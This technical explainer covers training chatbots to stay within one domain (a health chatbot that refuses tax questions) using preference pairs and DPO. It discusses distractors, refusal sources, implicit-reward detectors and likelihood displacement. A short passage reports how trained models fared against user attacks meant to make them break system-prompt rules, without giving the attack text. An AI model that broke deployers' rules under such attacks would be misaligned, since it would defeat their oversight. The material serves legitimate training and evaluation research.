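Human-written distractors were harder mainly because they stayed closer to the conversation. When a user was booking a flight to Miami, a question about the best beaches nearby followed more naturally than an abrupt request for a good book, though both were outside the chatbot's task. About two thirds of GPT-4 Turbo's distractors broke the rule on permitted topics, compared with one third of the human-written ones. The rest of the human-written distractors broke other rules, such as those on tone or the course of the conversation.

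Training on the version of the data made with Mixtral gave better results on these distractors, but the resulting model refused 3.3% of on-topic turns instead of 0.5%. This may be because Mixtral's distractors were closer to the topic and some on-topic messages remained among them after filtering.

Trainers can write near-misses, which are requests just outside the domain, and pair them with similar requests just inside it. For the health chatbot, "How much paracetamol can I give my child?" is in-domain, but changing "child" to "dog" makes it a veterinary question. "Can worrying about a tax audit raise my blood pressure?" is in-domain even though it mentions tax. Such examples make it harder for the model to rely on single words. Writing them also forces the deployer to decide where the boundary is, such as whether questions about health insurance are in-domain. If similar questions are labeled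 inconsistently, the model will probably treat them inconsistently too.

Existing methods for training classifiers can supply some of these examples. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) describes 4,000 simulated customer-service conversations from Amazon. Human annotators used one label for messages that had nothing to do with customer service and another for messages that left the main topic but still concerned customer service. The second label marks near-misses. Another label marks messages that return to something said earlier, which can look like a change of subject but are on-topic, so they would be good prompts for the in-domain half.

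A trainer can also keep the request the same and change the domain. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses this method to train a language model to classify requests. Each request appears twice, once with its correct label and a shortlist of possible purposes from another classifier, and once with the label "out of scope" and three other purposes, all incorrect. For preference pairs, the trainer could put the same physiotherapy question under a clinic's system prompt and then a bank's, and reverse which response is preferred. This only makes sense for a model that will serve several deployers, because a model with one fixed domain never receives the other system prompts. Randomly chosen domains will mostly be unrelated to the request, so the trainer would have to pick similar ones to get near-misses.

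### Fixed refusals and polite redirection

A fixed refusal is easy to produce and count. Yunis and colleagues found that string matching detected refusals much better than a small language model did. But a fixed refusal is often unhelpful, especially for near-misses. For example, someone who asks about paracetamol for a dog should be told to call a vet before giving the dog anything.

Sreedhar and colleagues also tried replies that lead the user back to the task. In one example, a user who is arranging an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions. The chatbot says that the questions are there for the user's protection and returns to resetting the password needed for the transfer. This is friendlier than "I am sorry!", but it answers a little of the off-topic question. If the preferred responses in the training data do this often, the model may learn that a short off-topic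 answer is acceptable if it then returns to the subject. A trainer who prefers redirection should check the examples for such answers, and will need people or a capable model to judge the results, because string matching won't reliably recognise redirection.

### Responses written in advance or sampled from the model

Yunis and colleagues took both the answers and the refusal from outside the model. This is simple, but the model may assign such text a low probability. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of preferred refusals when they trained a small chat model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. People wrote the refusals for one version, and the model generated them for the other, using a system prompt that made it refuse.

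The human-written refusals had high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For a response of N tokens, perplexity is P(y | x)^(−1/N), the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. The fever answer from earlier, with a probability of 0.072 over five steps, has a perplexity of about 1.7. A refusal whose tokens each have a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Li and colleagues report that training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training towards its own refusals did not. They give no figures for this comparison, and the refusals concerned unsafe requests rather than off-domain ones, but the method is easy to transfer. A trainer can tell the health chatbot's model to decline anything except health questions, collect its refusals of tax questions, and use them as preferred responses.

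Sampling is also useful for the dispreferred responses. A tax answer copied from a dataset may be one the model would never write, so making it less likely may do little about the tax answers the model does write. If the trainer samples the answer from the model without restriction, the pair targets the model's own behavior.

### Deciding which response to prefer

With the basic template, the label depends only on whether the prompt is in-domain. People are the obvious choice for judging near-misses, but keeping only the examples they agree on, a common way of cleaning human labels, can remove the most useful ones. Lei and colleagues kept only the in-domain questions on which all three annotators agreed, which is sensible for a test because it needs clear answers. A training set built this way would have few examples near the boundary, so it would be better to settle disagreements with a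 written rule than to drop the examples.

A classifier or a language model can label far more data. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes sampling several responses to each prompt and having an open model from OpenAI score them from 1 to 10. The trainers paired the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring. For most data, they kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Most of the scores measured helpfulness, and a judge told to score helpfulness would probably rate a thorough tax answer above any refusal. A domain trainer therefore has to describe the domain to the judge and specify that refusing is correct outside it.

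The dialogues from *CantTalkAboutThis* can help train such a judge. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) added them to the safety data used to train classifiers based on Llama-3.1 (8B). On benchmarks with custom policies, the average F1 score rose from 0.871 to 0.893 with one safety dataset and from 0.861 to 0.872 with another.

A trainer could also take the labels from VALID's likelihood ratio, which compares the general model's probability for a response with the guide model's. If the model produces both answers to the headache question and the health answer has the lower log ratio per token, the trainer labels it as preferred over the one about working hours. Keeping only pairs with a large gap between their ratios would remove uncertain cases. Training on these pairs puts the filter's decisions into the model's weights, so the deployer no longer needs to run the guide model with every response.

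This works for pairs that contrast two topics, but it can mislabel pairs that include a refusal. A guide model trained only on medical text has had no training on sentences like "I can only help with health questions." If the general model gives each token of that sentence a probability of 0.5 and the guide model gives it 0.005, the log ratio is about 6.6 per token. That is twice the 3.3 of the out-of-domain tax answer in the earlier example, so the labels would favour such an answer over the refusal. The trainer would have to include refusals in the guide model's training text or label them separately. The trained model would also learn the guide model's mistakes, such as its low probabilities for medical answers in an unfamiliar style. VALID's certificate would not apply to the trained model, because it depends on discarding responses.

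### Data sets that use preference pairs

Yunis and colleagues adapted their use of SFT and DPO from earlier work on refusal, including Brahman and colleagues (2024), who built the CoCoNot data set. They cite Brahman and colleagues as finding that a model can still respond unsafely after SFT on refusals of unsafe prompts. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, gave a better trade-off.

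In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a larger data set from 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules, then wrote about five user messages that fitted them and five that conflicted with at least one. The fitting messages were meant to keep the trained model useful and prevent needless refusals.

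Some of the conflicts are good near-misses. One test prompt describes an assistant that writes sales emails and must not engage with other topics. The user asks it for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, about a subscription they can't cancel. The request is for an email but has nothing to do with sales. Llama-3.1 (8B) wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained its purpose and asked for a product to promote.

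Mu and colleagues built 9,968 preference pairs from 1,000 of the system prompts, using GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones. Mistral 7B, a weaker model, wrote three responses to each message, and Claude selected the worst as the dispreferred one. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar approach, with candidate responses from models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

This saves the work of writing bad responses, but the pairs differ from the basic template. For an in-domain message, the dispreferred response is usually a poor answer rather than a refusal, so the pair penalises needless refusals only indirectly. A strong and a weak model also differ in style and knowledge, and the trained model may learn these differences along with the rules.

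Mu and colleagues tested the trained models on 14 system prompts held out of the training data, each with a rule to stay on task. One test had 239 handwritten messages, some fitting the rules and some conflicting with them. About half of these cases also had a list of banned words. The other test had 504 cases designed to distract the model with worked examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample. The table shows the percentage of cases the models passed after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO.

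| Model | Handwritten, SFT | Handwritten, SFT and DPO | Distractors, SFT | Distractors, SFT and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 46.0 | 64.9 | 24.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 35.6 | 56.5 | 26.6 | 52.2 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 31.0 | 45.6 | 26.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 37.7 | 56.9 | 31.5 | 74.0 |

DPO improved every model on both tests, by 15 to 21 percentage points on the handwritten messages and by 23 to 43 on the distractors. The SFT data already contained GPT-4o's preferred responses, so these pairs mainly added bad examples. Mu and colleagues also credit the negative examples, and suggest that they suit rules with clear right and wrong answers. However, the DPO data included 20,000 further pairs from two other collections, so the results don't show how much the 9,968 pairs achieved by themselves. In half of the further pairs, the dispreferred response followed a different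 system prompt, and in the other half it answered a version of the request with looser constraints.

The gains did not extend reliably to deliberate attacks. On a test in which users try to make the model break rules, Llama 3 (8B) scored 72.9% before DPO and 72.7% after it, while OLMo 2 fell from 76.9% to 69.5%. On attacks that human players had written for an online game, Llama 3 (8B) improved from 73.1% to 77.1%, but Qwen 2.5 fell from 63.9% to 54.9%. The training messages contained conflicts with the rules, some quite forceful, but the attacks use tricks that those messages probably don't cover well.

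## Direct Preference Optimization and the implicit reward

Before DPO, trainers used preference pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, they first train a reward model from preference pairs to score responses, then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses score higher. This requires several models and a steady supply of new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that trainers can pursue the same objective with a loss computed directly from the pairs.

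### Reward minus a penalty for change

Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to request x. For the health chatbot, refusing a tax question might earn 1 and answering it 0. A model trained only to maximise reward may settle on a single high-scoring response, or drift into text unlike anything the reward model learned to judge. The RLHF objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. If P is the model in training and P₀ is the reference model, the trainer wants to maximise, for each request,

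(average reward of responses drawn from P) − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y | x) × ln [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

The sum covers every possible response. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. It is large when the trained model often gives responses that have very low probability under the reference model.

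Suppose only two responses to the tax question are possible, and the reference model refuses with probability 0.02 and answers with probability 0.98. If training raises the refusal probability to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98), or about 3.2. The average reward rises from 0.02 to 0.9, a gain of 0.88. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.32, so the change improves the objective. With β = 1, the penalty is 3.2, which is larger than the gain, so the change makes the objective worse.

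### The optimal model

The objective has an exact solution. The optimal model P⋆ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

P⋆(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. To see why this is the best possible model, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

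r(x, y) = β ln [P⋆(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Putting this expression into the objective and simplifying gives β ln Z(x) − β × KL(P ‖ P⋆). Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward, so training cannot change it. The objective is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means P equals P⋆. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of e¹⁰, from about 0.02 to about 450, so the optimal model refuses 99.8% of the time.

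Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, which makes the formula for P⋆ hard to use directly. DPO avoids this problem by using the second formula, which expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities.

### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects rewards to choices between two items. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ as

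σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Since both responses answer the same request, β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

The DPO loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed preference:

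loss = −ln σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, dropping Z(x) does not restrict what a model can learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the request lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model. The implicit reward can represent one member of each set of equivalent reward functions.

The penalty now enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, instead of appearing as a separate term. How well this works depends on the labels. If labellers choose y⁺ 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the difference in implicit rewards is 1, and a larger difference raises it. Domain labels are usually unanimous, because labellers always prefer a refusal of the tax question. The loss then keeps falling however large the difference becomes, so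 how far the model moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and the trainer follows one pair through training. The preferred response refuses the tax question, and the dispreferred response answers it.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal (preferred) | −20 | −18 | 0.1 × 2 = +0.2 |
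| Tax answer (dispreferred) | −15 | −25 | 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0 |

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. After training, the difference in rewards is 1.2, so the Bradley–Terry probability is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 and the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26.

The tax answer was about 148 times as likely as the refusal before training, and the refusal is about 1,100 times as likely as the tax answer afterwards. The ratio between them has changed by a factor of e^12, or about 163,000. With β = 1, a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, would have been enough for the same loss. A high β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model, because a small change in the ratio already produces a large reward and further change would reduce the loss only slightly.

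Most of the difference in this example comes from the tax answer becoming less likely. The loss would be the same if the refusal had fallen to −22 and the tax answer to −29, which is how likelihood displacement can occur.

### What the gradient does

Training changes the weights a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss most quickly. The gradient, which determines this direction, is

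−β × σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) × [∇ ln P(y⁺ | x) − ∇ ln P(y⁻ | x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A training step moves against the gradient, so the two terms in the bracket push the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred one's down. The middle factor sets how strongly the pair counts. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. In the worked example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.23. The β at the front scales the whole step.

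Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the middle factor could make the model degenerate. The factor also helps with domain training, because pairs about topics far from health soon become easy and lose influence, while near-misses that the model still gets wrong keep theirs. However, a mislabelled pair also keeps a high weight, because the model continues to disagree with its label. A few inconsistent labels near the boundary could therefore have a disproportionate influence.

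### How close the optimum comes to a filter

The formula for P⋆ allows a direct comparison with filtering. Suppose every in-domain response, including a refusal, has a reward of 1 and every out-of-domain response has a reward of 0. For a given request, let s be the reference model's total probability of giving an in-domain response. The optimal model's odds of staying in-domain are then

e^(1/β) × s / (1 − s)

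With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The result depends heavily on the starting share. The last column of the table gives the average number of draws from the reference model it would take to find an in-domain response with a perfect filter, one that always recognises the domain.

| In-domain share of the reference model | Out-of-domain share of the optimal model | Draws needed by a perfect filter |
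| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 0.00005 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 0.0045 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.98 | 1,000,000 |

If the reference model refuses a tax question half the time, the optimal model almost never answers it. If the reference model refuses it once in a million attempts, the optimal model still answers it 98% of the time. A perfect filter would block these answers. If limited to five draws, it would abstain about 3% of the time when the reference model's refusal rate is one half, 95% when the rate is about 1%, and nearly always when the rate is one in a million. Abstaining is an acceptable result for a tax question.

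As β approaches 0, the multiplier grows without limit and the out-of-domain share goes to zero in all three cases. The multiplier is the same for every in-domain response, so their relative probabilities do not change. In the limit, the optimal model therefore has the same distribution as a perfect filter that samples from the reference model until it gets an in-domain response. Small changes in β can greatly change the out-of-domain share. At β = 0.05, the share in the third case falls from 0.98 to 0.002. At β = 1, the second case would still be about 97% out-of-domain.

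A trained model could do better or worse than the figures in the table, which describe the ideal optimum. They assume that the reward is correct for every response to every request, whereas a trainer has a few thousand pairs and relies on the model to generalise from them. Training also usually stops before it reaches any optimum. The assumed reward gap of 1 is somewhat arbitrary too, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that labellers choose the in-domain response 73% of the time, so unanimous labels imply a larger gap and a stricter optimum.

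Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO balances reward against KL divergence from the reference model. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. For any given KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. The test compares DPO only with other methods, so it doesn't show how far the trained model was from the theoretical optimum.

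Other experiments show that a model can rank responses well and still not produce the good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the model's probability of giving a correct response has grown by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1, this factor is the multiplier from the table. They also trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes through a graph. The preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start, and the dispreferred route did not. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, but the model generated no correct routes.

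A deployer should therefore be careful about using ranking accuracy to measure success. A health chatbot might assign refusals higher implicit rewards than tax answers in every held-out pair and still answer most tax questions. Sampling responses and counting refusals is a more direct test.

### Choosing the reference model

The reference model determines how often the wanted responses occur at the start of training, and the implicit penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

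The reference model is usually one that has already had SFT. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses in the pairs. If it isn't available, they suggest first training the reference model to reproduce the preferred responses, which makes it more similar to the unknown source of the data. They did this for a dialogue task, fine-tuning a pretrained model with 2.8 billion weights on the preferred responses before applying DPO. In its guide to DPO fine-tuning, OpenAI also recommends starting with SFT on some of the preferred responses and continuing with DPO from the resulting model. Mu and colleagues also applied SFT before DPO in their system-prompt experiments.

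The table above shows why this order makes sense for domain training. If a general model almost never refuses tax questions, DPO has to raise the probability of a refusal from an extremely low level. A short round of SFT on refusals could first move the model from the third row to the second or first, where the same β has a much larger effect on its behaviour.

SFT can also introduce faults that DPO then preserves. If the SFT model gives worse medical answers than the original, the penalty keeps the trained model close to those answers unless the pairs correct them. The trainer should measure the quality of in-domain answers both before freezing the reference model and after DPO. Excessive refusals are easier to correct because the in-domain pairs reward answering over refusing.

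Published values of β vary widely. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiment. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 in its fine-tuning service, which is closing and no longer takes new users, and describes higher values as more conservative. A value that works on one data set may not work on another, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. To lower an answer's log-probability by 10, each token must become about 5% less likely on average in a 200-token tax answer, but about 63% less likely in a ten-token answer.

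### The implicit reward as a domain detector

After training, a deployer could keep the reference model and compute the implicit reward of each new response. A low value might indicate that the response is out of domain. The deployer would then have a detector without training another model, but would have to run both models on every response.

The idea resembles VALID, but a low implicit reward suggests an out-of-domain response, whereas in VALID a high ratio does. This is because the implicit reward has the domain-trained model in the numerator, while VALID has its guide model in the denominator.

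More importantly, a DPO-trained model, unlike the guide model, is still a general model that can write tax advice, and training may have made it less likely to do so only for requests like those in the training pairs. Both models in the implicit reward also condition on the request, while only one does in VALID, so a carefully worded prompt can change both probabilities.

Even an ideal implicit reward has a weakness as a detector, because it leaves out Z(x), the part of the reward that depends on the request. The table shows the implicit rewards the optimal model would give in three situations, with the same rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1.

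| Request and response | Reference model's in-domain share | True reward | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health question, health answer | 0.99 | 1 | +0.001 |
| Tax question that the reference model often refuses, tax answer | 0.5 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Tax question that it almost never refuses, tax answer | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.002 |

The health answer and the last tax answer have nearly the same implicit reward, although their true rewards differ by 1. The implicit reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, and in both situations the optimal model is almost the same as the reference model. In theory, a threshold at exactly zero would still separate the two answers, but ordinary training errors would probably hide the gap of 0.003. The detector would work best on requests where the reference model was undecided, and badly on requests the optimal model gets wrong,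 where a deployer most needs a second check.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested a closely related ratio, dividing a pretrained model's probability for a text by that of a version fine-tuned on in-distribution text. The implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the inverse of this ratio, with a model trained by DPO instead of SFT.

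The ratio detected whole texts from distant sources very well. Zhang and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With Llama 2 fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, the ratio's AUROC was 1.00 against film reviews and several other collections. Without the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008 on one set of film reviews, because short texts tend to have high probabilities whatever their subject. The ratio's AUROC was lower, about 0.92, on a collection of user requests in which the unsupported requests resembled the supported ones.

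Questions were harder because they are often too short to reveal much. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a specialised model answer each question and scored the answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that have them, which suggests how an answer can show that a question is outside the model's speciality. They compared several versions of the ratio, including one that used the probabilities of the answer alone, as VALID's guide model does, and one that used its probabilities given the question, as the implicit reward does. The table shows their AUROC for two models based on Llama 2, with three sets of general questions as the out-of-distribution data.

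| Specialised model | General questions | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For the law model, the version that uses the question ranked answers in the wrong order. Its score of 0.005 means it almost always rated answers to general questions as more typical of the law model's training than answers to legal ones. A deployer could reverse the score, but the same reversal would ruin the mathematics detector. The missing Z(x) might explain a weak signal but not a reversed one. The answer-only version was safer for the law model and somewhat worse for the mathematics model. These models were trained with SFT rather than DPO, so the results are only indirect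 evidence about implicit rewards, but they are a good reason to test the direction of the score before using it.

### How implicit rewards generalise

Other researchers have tested DPO's implicit reward directly, though on a different task. They measured how often it was higher for the preferred response than for the dispreferred one in new pairs. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so leaving out Z(x) does not change which one scores higher. The researchers compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs as the DPO model. The explicit reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs a score.

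Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on chat, instruction-following and summarisation data, using models with two and seven billion parameters. The two kinds performed about equally on new pairs from the training distribution, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other data sets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

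These losses are modest, but they can affect later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, a small Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 on a standard instruction-following test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. A trainer who wants to label more domain pairs automatically would probably do better with a separate reward model.

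Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference. They trained both kinds of reward on general chat or mathematics data, using six models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
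| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward was clearly worse than the explicit reward model when the wording changed and the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit reward was better after training on chat, but both were close to chance after training on mathematics. This only partly agrees with Lin and colleagues, who found that the explicit model did better even when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. The data sets differ, and neither comparison settles how implicit rewards behave on unfamiliar subjects. The pairs also contrast better and worse responses, so accuracy on mathematics does not show whether a reward distinguishes mathematics from health.

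The effect of wording was much stronger in a controlled experiment. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred ones that disagreed. After training, both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

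A result far below chance means that training moved the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that an explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of a response, which is often similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Tokens that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability, so raising the probability of "agree" can lower that of another word for agreement. They also proved that, in a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%.

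This is a particular concern for models trained with a fixed refusal. A detector based on their implicit reward might score "I can only help with health questions" high and "That's outside what I can discuss" low, although both are refusals. Varied refusals in the training pairs would probably reduce the problem, but Razin and colleagues did not test this.

The implicit reward may be useful for choosing between responses to the same familiar request. Little evidence supports using it as a general detector with a single threshold, and an explicit classifier or a guide model is a better choice for that purpose.

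### Confidence after DPO

A deployer might use the trained model's own probabilities as a simpler signal. If the health chatbot refuses with a probability of 0.55, the request may be near the boundary, and the deployer could pass it to a person. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that responses given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared how SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) affect calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same data with each method, then tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks, including news classification, school mathematics and general knowledge. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether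 its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. SFT improved both considerably. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, which rewards a model for matching how often each response occurs in the data. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios and can always fall further if the model's probabilities become more extreme.

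The paper concludes that DPO makes confidence less reliable, but its results are mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.117, which the paper attributes to the model's higher accuracy. Average AUROC fell by 0.021, nearly all of it from the school mathematics benchmark, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. AUROC rose or stayed about the same on four of the other six benchmarks and fell on two. The evidence that DPO does harm is much weaker than the evidence that SFT helps.

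The experiment measured confidence in correct answers rather than in domain membership, but overconfidence could cause the same problem for a domain model. Xie and colleagues used confidence to decide when a model should look up extra documents. The original Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, looked them up for about 25% to 30% of questions whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, because its confidence was usually near 0 or 1. After SFT, the rate went from under 2% to over 83% across the same range of thresholds. A health service would need that kind of control to send its most doubtful requests to a person. With a DPO-trained model, it should check how the refusal probabilities are distributed before relying on a threshold.

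## When training lowers the probability of in-domain answers too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The earlier pair was a refusal of a tax question and an answer to it, with β = 0.1. If training lowers the refusal's log-probability from −20 to −24 and the tax answer's from −15 to −35, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 and 0.1 × (−20) = −2.0. The difference is 1.6, so the loss is −ln σ(1.6), or about 0.18. This is lower than the 0.26 in the earlier example, where the refusal became more likely, yet the model is now about 55 times less likely to give that refusal than before training.

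Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though it also lowers the loss.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when these two become less likely, others become more likely. The two exact texts had a combined probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would hardly matter by itself. But training that makes one refusal less likely tends to make similar refusals less likely too. Suppose refusals of this kind make up 30% of the model's responses to tax questions, answers like the dispreferred one make up 60%, and everything else makes up 10%. If training reduces the refusals to 10% and the dispreferred kind of answer to 1%, everything else grows to 89%, and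 the DPO loss contains no term for those other responses.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains why DPO permits this. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every possible response, but the paper proves that the DPO loss also corresponds to an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. Under that objective, the probabilities of other responses can grow without penalty. If one of those responses has a reward at least as high as every response in the data, the optimal model gives each response in the data at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The tax question meets this condition because a differently worded refusal would deserve the same reward.

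If the lost probability goes to such a refusal, the deployer loses nothing. If it goes to gibberish, the chatbot becomes less useful but still doesn't give tax advice. The shift is harmful if the probability goes to other tax answers that the training pairs didn't contain. Those answers may be ordinary text, so evidence that probability moved to out-of-distribution text doesn't show that it moved to forbidden answers.

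*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model already favours while the probabilities of both responses in the pair fall. For a model that readily answers tax questions, those favoured outputs may well be other tax answers. This is another reason to sample dispreferred answers from the model itself.

### Labels that never disagree

Domain labels make displacement harder to control because the in-domain response in a pair is always preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of labellers prefer one response, the reward gap is ln [p / (1 − p)], which grows without limit as p approaches 1. At DPO's optimum, the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by that gap divided by β.

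| Labellers who prefer the response | Reward gap | Change in log ratio at β = 0.1 | Change in log ratio at β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Raising β therefore doesn't help when the labels are unanimous, because the optimum then gives the dispreferred response zero probability at every β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In their toy experiment with three possible responses and consistent preferences between them, DPO learned to always give the top response, however strong a penalty β was meant to impose.

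Small samples have the same effect. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and the preference will then look unanimous in the data. This could easily happen with near-misses, such as a question about health insurance. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because its separate reward model usually underfits such data and never assigns extreme rewards.

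The deployer wants the tax answer to have a probability of zero, but β was also supposed to protect everything else the model does, including its medical answers. The dispreferred response in the in-domain pairs is a refusal, and unlimited pressure against refusing health questions could also weaken refusals of similar questions just outside the domain.

### Measurements during training

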